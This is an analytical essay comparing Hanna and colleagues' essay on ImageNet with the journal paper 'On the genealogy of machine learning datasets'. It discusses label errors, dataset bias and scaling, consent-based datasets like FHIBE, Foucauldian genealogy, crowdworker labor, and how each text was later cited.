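Hanna and colleagues write about offensive labels in ImageNet but not about incorrect ones. Many labels are wrong, even among the contest's 50,000 validation images. Researchers normally use these images for scoring because the organizers never released the labels of the official test images. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained people relabel the whole validation set with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, although ImageNet gives each image a single label, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

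Some of the mistakes are due to a lack of expertise. Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images of wild animals. The specialists rejected 12.3 percent of them, including 7 percent of the bird images and 27 percent of the reptile images. The black-footed ferret is rare and nocturnal, and 98 percent of the images in its category were wrong. The bird categories are also skewed toward the United States. Of the 25 categories that each cover a single bird species, 60 percent are for birds found in the United States, where only 8.4 percent of the world's bird species live.

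Other mistakes come from how ImageNet's makers built it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks, while most of the training images show canoes. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures for it show sunglasses, which have their own category. A program can reliably get such images right only by learning the quirks of ImageNet's labeling.

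Wrong labels lower some programs' scores more than others, so they can change the ranking. With the new labels, Volkov and colleagues measured gains of up to 1.2 percent for ordinary image classifiers and 5 to 6 percent for language models that can also read images. Part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, which now accepts the name of any of several objects, but the old labels clearly put the language models at a disadvantage.

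The problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors are errors in the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reported that several models already matched people's considered judgments better than the original labels did. Attempts to build harder tests can make the problem worse, because mislabeled images can be mistaken for difficult ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that good models tend to get wrong, and found that 32 percent of the 5,464 images it could trace to ImageNet and check had no correct label.

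Faults like these would matter less if researchers spread their work over many datasets. Bernard Koch, Denton, Hanna and Jacob Foster studied this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using five years of papers from the website Papers With Code. According to Communications of the ACM, eight datasets, including ImageNet, each appeared more than 500 times, while most datasets appeared in fewer than ten papers. Denton and Hanna, who had co-written the essay, thus soon supplied some of the evidence it lacked. Such concentration carries one dataset's mistakes into many results, though it doesn't make a benchmark misleading.

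### The "logic of accumulation"

The essay also objects to collecting more data as the remedy when a system fails a group of people. Researchers often blame such failures on training data with too few examples of the group, and the obvious response is to collect more, often without asking anyone. Hanna and colleagues call this a "logic of accumulation." They object that it reduces fairness to having enough data, which leaves the solution to companies that already have the most data and computing power.

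"Lines of Sight" uses a June 2020 Twitter exchange as its example. PULSE, a Duke University program that makes sharp faces out of blurry ones, had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that the program made everyone look white because it had learned from mostly white faces, and that with training pictures from Senegal it would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning could not be reduced to biased data and that many scholars had already explained why. The essay discloses that Hanna and Denton were on Gebru's team.

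Hanna and colleagues present LeCun's remark as an example of the belief that better data will "inevitably" solve all such problems. This is unfair to LeCun, who was explaining one program's failure, probably correctly, and who later wrote that the data was only one of several sources of bias. But Gebru made a valid point that his explanation didn't address. PULSE invents a plausible face, so even a perfectly balanced training set would not make it safe for the police to identify a suspect with it. Gebru argued more broadly in a tutorial that month that fairness "is not just about datasets, and it's not just about math".

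The essay's example of harmful collection is Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM released in 2019 to help make face recognition work better for more kinds of people. IBM took about one million images from a research collection of Flickr photographs that Yahoo had published in 2014, rather than scraping millions from Flickr, as Hanna and colleagues say. The photographers had chosen licenses that allowed reuse, but IBM didn't ask the people in the pictures, so the essay is right about consent. Withdrawing a dataset doesn't necessarily stop people from using it. According to Communications of the ACM, Microsoft withdrew MS Celeb, its collection of pictures of 100,000 people, in 2019 after the Financial Times found that people had not given permission. A conference workshop used a reduced copy almost six months later.

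However, small organizations can evidently scrape data on a huge scale, as large companies do. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a collection of 5.8 billion web images with captions, though training a large model on it still takes a great deal of computing power.

LAION's datasets also allow a test of whether larger collections are cleaner. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and two colleagues compared a LAION dataset of 400 million images with one of 2 billion. A program that detects hateful language flagged a nearly 12 percent higher share of captions in the larger dataset. But LAION had also used a looser filter for that dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

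In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), the group followed this up by testing 14 models, each trained on either 400 million or 2 billion images. The models classified standardized photographs of faces using a set of labels that included "criminal". In the larger models, training on the bigger dataset raised the probability of this label by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men. In the smaller models, it lowered the probability by 20 and 47 percent, respectively. As Hanna and colleagues argued, more data doesn't remove bias by itself, but these results don't show that it always adds bias.

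The essay ends with questions about whether the people in a dataset know they are in it, whether they can opt out and whether the workers were paid fairly. Sony AI tried to build a dataset for which all the answers would be yes. Alice Xiang and colleagues described this dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in Nature in 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They also reported details such as their age, ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. When Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on the images, some were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the team traced part of the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group.

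FHIBE shows that a useful benchmark doesn't require scraping. It is less clear whether the same method could supply training data, since ImageNet has almost 1,400 times as many images as FHIBE. The essay's concern about who can afford the remedy also remains. Communications of the ACM warned that more careful collection could further concentrate the work in the institutions "with the deepest pockets", and FHIBE came from a multinational company.

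## The essay compared with the journal paper, and how each was used

Hanna and colleagues made their case against accumulating data three times, and the essay was the second. In *Bringing the People Back In*, a short paper for a machine learning workshop in July 2020, Denton, Hanna and colleagues proposed a program of research on the history of datasets. The essay's five authors wrote it with Morgan Klaus Scheuerman. The essay followed in December. Denton, Hanna and colleagues, the same five who wrote the essay, published the journal paper, *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, online on 24 September 2021.

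The essay came out nine months before the journal paper, although it looks like a popular version of it because it is much easier to read. The journal paper doesn't cite the essay. The authors may still have worked on both at once, since three reviewers had to approve the journal paper before publication. All three texts contain nearly the same sentence, a complaint that efforts to collect more data on marginalized groups are often "exploitative or extractive".

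### The research plan

The workshop paper set out four questions, each with its own method:

- How do the makers of datasets explain their decisions? The team would read datasets and their documentation as texts.
- How did particular benchmarks come about? The team would interview the people who made them and others who had worked on them.
- How do benchmarks gain authority? Here the plan was to study citations and the links between institutions.
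- How do researchers collect and label data today? The team would observe computer science laboratories in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

The journal paper takes up the second question for a single dataset, ImageNet, but uses only texts. Denton and Hanna pursued the third in their study of dataset use with Koch and Foster. Dropping the interviews limited the paper, because the sources for ImageNet's history are largely what Li and her colleagues chose to tell audiences, often years later. An interview might have settled something they never published, such as what they paid the workers.

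### Genealogy and archaeology

The French philosopher Michel Foucault took the term "genealogy" from Friedrich Nietzsche. Denton and colleagues follow Foucault in defining it as an interpretive method that traces how practices, concepts and ways of speaking emerged and changed under particular historical conditions. It is meant to show how power fits people into roles, such as that of the Mechanical Turk worker in ImageNet's case. A genealogist asks how someone clicking on pictures came to be treated as an interchangeable pair of eyes, and how research funding, the demands of academic publishing and Amazon's marketplace made this seem normal.

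Foucault had earlier used a method he called archaeology to find the limits of what people in a given period could say or think. A scholar applying it to computer vision might ask why researchers in 2009 could call a search result "accurate" without explaining what makes a word accurate for a picture. A scholar using genealogy would also ask how relations of power produced that way of talking.

Crawford and Paglen use "archeology" more loosely. They describe digging through the "material layers" of hundreds of image collections and cataloguing the values behind them, and present ImageNet Roulette as part of this method. They start from a dataset's contents, such as its category tree and photographs, while Denton and colleagues start from what ImageNet's makers wrote and said about it.

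Denton and colleagues consider both kinds of archaeology insufficient. They say that Crawford and Paglen, in their version, promise that people can remove a dataset's bias once they have exposed its hidden assumptions. This is a misreading, because Crawford and Paglen call the automated interpretation of images "inherently social and political" and suggest that getting computers to describe what they see may always be a problem. The two groups differ more in the material they study than in what they hope to achieve. Looking through the images can turn up a slur that no conference talk would mention, and the talks can help explain how it got there.

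Denton and colleagues also depart from Foucault. They say their genealogy is "not an amoral endeavor", and they want it to lead to technical standards that others can challenge.

### Fifteen texts and three themes

The journal paper uses critical discourse analysis, which studies how the language of texts reflects and supports power relations. Denton and colleagues list 15 sources. Ten are by or about ImageNet's makers, including three recorded talks by Li and a news article. The other five are by researchers who built on ImageNet or worked on related problems.

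None of the 15 texts is by a worker. Denton and colleagues explain that such texts "do not readily exist in the historical record", and that they wanted texts with institutional weight. A year earlier, the team had planned interviews that could have created the missing record, which weakens the first reason. They also don't say how they chose passages from the texts, so readers can't tell how typical the quotations are.

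Their first theme is the importance of data. In the early 2000s Li worked on few-shot learning, which teaches a program to recognize an object from a handful of pictures. Li later said this was out of necessity, because the web had few images and digital cameras were expensive. Google researchers had already written about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of web text for training language programs. After AlexNet, computer vision researchers borrowed the phrase for images, and Google built JFT-300, an internal collection of 300 million images. Other fields made their own versions of ImageNet. MusicNet, for example, has more than a million labels marking the notes in 330 classical recordings.

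This history fills a gap in the essay, which says that AI could have taken other paths but doesn't name one. Few-shot learning was a real alternative, although Li's explanation suggests she would have moved on from it as soon as she had enough pictures. The theory that Denton and colleagues build on this history is weaker. They say ImageNet's makers treated accumulation as "an end in itself", but they define the ideology behind it as the belief that more data makes systems more accurate, which makes collecting data a means to accuracy. Experiments can also test that belief, and the researchers who built JFT-300 did get state-of-the-art results with that dataset.

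In the most original part of the journal paper, Denton and colleagues argue that ImageNet's makers assumed that a picture has a correct noun that anyone can see. In talks, Li cited brain regions devoted to recognizing objects and young children who learn thousands of categories without being taught. In 2012 Li described an experiment in which people saw a picture for a fraction of a second and then wrote down what was in it. The audience laughed when Li said that the student who wrote one description was "not special". Denton and colleagues take the remark to imply that everybody sees the same way.

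A joke is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The workers' votes are better, because ImageNet's makers used them to settle disagreements as if there were always one right answer, even for a label like "kleptomaniac". This assumption also hides how much the pictures depend on who took them. Denton and colleagues point out that ImageNet associates trout with fishing trophies and lobsters with dinner.

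The argument about labor follows from the one about meaning. If everyone sees alike, it doesn't matter who does the labeling, and a research team can choose its labelers by cost and speed. This helps explain how Li could describe Mechanical Turk as a "tool that could scale" when it consisted of 49,000 people. ImageNet's makers also called the workers "heroes". Denton and colleagues object that the workers were anonymous and had no say in the dataset's design, unlike heroes, who are named and act on their own initiative. They contrast this portrayal with an artwork by Mimi Ọnụọha that depicts the couches and kitchen tables where people label images.

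### What the essay gains and loses

| | Essay (Hanna and colleagues) | Journal paper (Denton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Herzberg's death | Research on unfair algorithms |
| ImageNet's makers | Li as the main character | "Discursive figures" |
| Theory | Genealogy, briefly and without Foucault | Foucault and infrastructure studies |
| Workers | A few sentences | One of three themes |
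| ImageNet's size | "largest publicly available" dataset | "one of the largest human-annotated" datasets |
| Ending | Whether datasets serve "the many" | Better practices for making datasets |

The essay and the journal paper use almost the same words to tell the story of the reviewers who rejected Li's grant proposals. The journal paper cites a 2017 Quartz article by Dave Gershgorn as its source for the story. The passages on accumulating data are just as close in wording. In the essay, larger datasets will supposedly "eventually morph into" unbiased ones, and in the journal paper they will "in the limit, converge" to an unbiased one.

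Denton and colleagues are more careful about ImageNet's place in history. They present Tiny Images as an earlier collection made in much the same way, and acknowledge that deep learning had already had successes in speech recognition and other fields. But their account of the cleanup is no better than the essay's. They write that ImageNet's makers removed about half the pictures of people five days after the release of ImageNet Roulette, but don't mention that the review had begun a year earlier.

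The essay is much easier for a newcomer to follow than the journal paper. Hanna and colleagues explain what training data is and how a network comes to respond to a cat's ears, which the journal paper assumes readers already know. They also give examples of people whom AI has harmed. Faulty face recognition led to the wrongful arrest of at least two Black men, identity checks locked transgender drivers out of Uber, and automated decisions have hurt people on welfare. But the essay doesn't connect any of these cases to ImageNet, and a welfare system need not use images at all. The journal paper covers such harms mostly by citing other work, which is less vivid but also less likely to make readers assume a connection to ImageNet that nobody has shown.

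The essay's most serious omission is the theory of infrastructure, by which Denton and colleagues mean the tools and routines that other work depends on. People tend to stop noticing infrastructure once it works, and researchers who use a dataset every day likewise forget that somebody had to choose its categories and pictures. Denton and colleagues call this naturalization. They say it happens faster because textbooks barely cover how to make a dataset, papers that introduce datasets leave out many of the decisions, and the people who label the data often live far from those who use it. The essay asserts that the industry treats benchmark scores as objective, and naturalization would explain why.

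The essay also drops most of the analysis of labor, though writing for a general audience didn't require this cut. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article Gebru co-wrote for Noema, explains Mechanical Turk in a few lines. A thousand strangers can label a million images if each labels a thousand, for as little as a few cents per task.

The essay replaces the theory with a story in which Li has a bold idea, senior colleagues discourage her, reviewers insult her, and she turns out to be right. This makes the history easy to remember, but it is an odd form for a genealogy, which is supposed to look past individual founders to the conditions they worked in. Denton and colleagues say that they treat ImageNet's makers "less as biographical beings" than as figures through whom ideas pass, but they also tell the story about the reviewers.

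The journal paper is gentler toward ImageNet. Denton and colleagues write that their main aim is not to question the dataset's legitimacy, and they praise its makers for documenting their work more openly than most of the field. The essay has no such disclaimer, but it includes more about its authors' connection to Gebru. The journal paper describes her exchange with LeCun and thanks her for comments, but it doesn't mention that Hanna and Denton had belonged to her team.

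### Does it matter where a dataset came from?

A critic could accuse both texts of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something by its origins instead of its merits. The location of Li's office has no bearing on whether a picture shows a kayak, and researchers found ImageNet's wrong labels by looking at the images again, without needing a history of the project. ImageNet's makers have also updated the categories for people, as Luccioni and Crawford note, so a history of the original list may not describe what someone downloads today.

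Denton and colleagues have a good reply to this objection, though they don't present it as one. They want history to show where somebody made a choice, because the next team can choose differently. They say that people can intervene when they design, collect and maintain a dataset. For example, anyone looking through the finished dataset could find the woman labeled "kleptomaniac", but fixing the process that put her there requires knowing about the yes-or-no question workers were asked, which Yang and colleagues blamed.

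A dataset's origins also matter as long as their effects continue. Luccioni gives the example of predictive policing, where a model trained on racist images might associate a group of people with crime. Only tests of the model can establish that it has such a fault, though the dataset's history can help explain it.

Every dataset could have been different, including the good ones, so showing this about ImageNet doesn't show that it is bad. The most basic objection to ImageNet's person categories is that they involve judging identity by appearance, which Luccioni and Crawford call automated essentialism. That would be just as wrong whatever the categories' history. The essay's claim that nobody can understand AI systems without understanding their datasets is therefore too strong if understanding a dataset means knowing its history. An engineer can measure which people a system fails without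 knowing where its pictures came from, though finding out why may well require some history.

### Who used which text

The essay is dated 20 December 2020. Gebru had left Google at the beginning of that month after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google said that it had accepted her resignation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models could be too big, a question close to the essay's argument about accumulation. The essay still calls Gebru co-lead of the Ethical AI team and says that Hanna and Denton "are members of Gebru's team", so the text was probably finished before she left.

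ImageNet Roulette, the withdrawal of Tiny Images and the review of ImageNet's categories for people all came before the essay, so they are not evidence that the essay changed a dataset.

Visible use of the essay has been modest. The website 3 Quarks Daily, which collects writing from other publications, ran an excerpt. Researchers and teachers have mostly used the academic papers. *Research summary* (Royer, 2020) described the workshop paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in September 2020, three months before the essay appeared. The Social Science Research Council includes *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* in an online citation library. In slides for a talk about ImageNet at csv,conf, a conference on data, Hanna (2023) credited the journal paper for the section on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of data.

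One classroom exercise asks students to live with a few printed images from large datasets for at least a week and then respond to them in any form they like. Its reading list includes the journal paper but not the essay. The essay appears only in a footnote to the accompanying article, alongside the journal paper. The exercise grew out of a project that mailed such images to people as postcards. Hanna was one of the participants, so the exercise isn't a fully independent sign of interest.

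*Drawing Imagenet*, an art project of hand drawings of 100 of the contest's categories, shows why the essay's influence is hard to trace. It quotes the journal paper repeatedly, including the line about trout and lobsters, but never cites the essay. It also credits the journal paper for saying that AlexNet won "by a previously unimaginable margin", a phrase that had already appeared in the essay. When a passage appears in both, a citation to the journal paper doesn't show whether the essay was read. Academic citations are also a poor measure of a magazine's readership.

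Hanna later became director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and wrote a popular book with Bender, *The AI Con* (2025). The book uses some of the same kinds of example as the essay, including the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit after a false face recognition match. But its opening chapter attributes the rise of deep learning to cheaper chips and plentiful web data, then moves on to the secret auction in which Google bought Hinton's company for $44 million, without mentioning ImageNet. *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025), a review of the book, lists ImageNet among the "companies" that preside over hidden labor. ImageNet was never a company, and this mention differs considerably from the essay's account of how Li built it.
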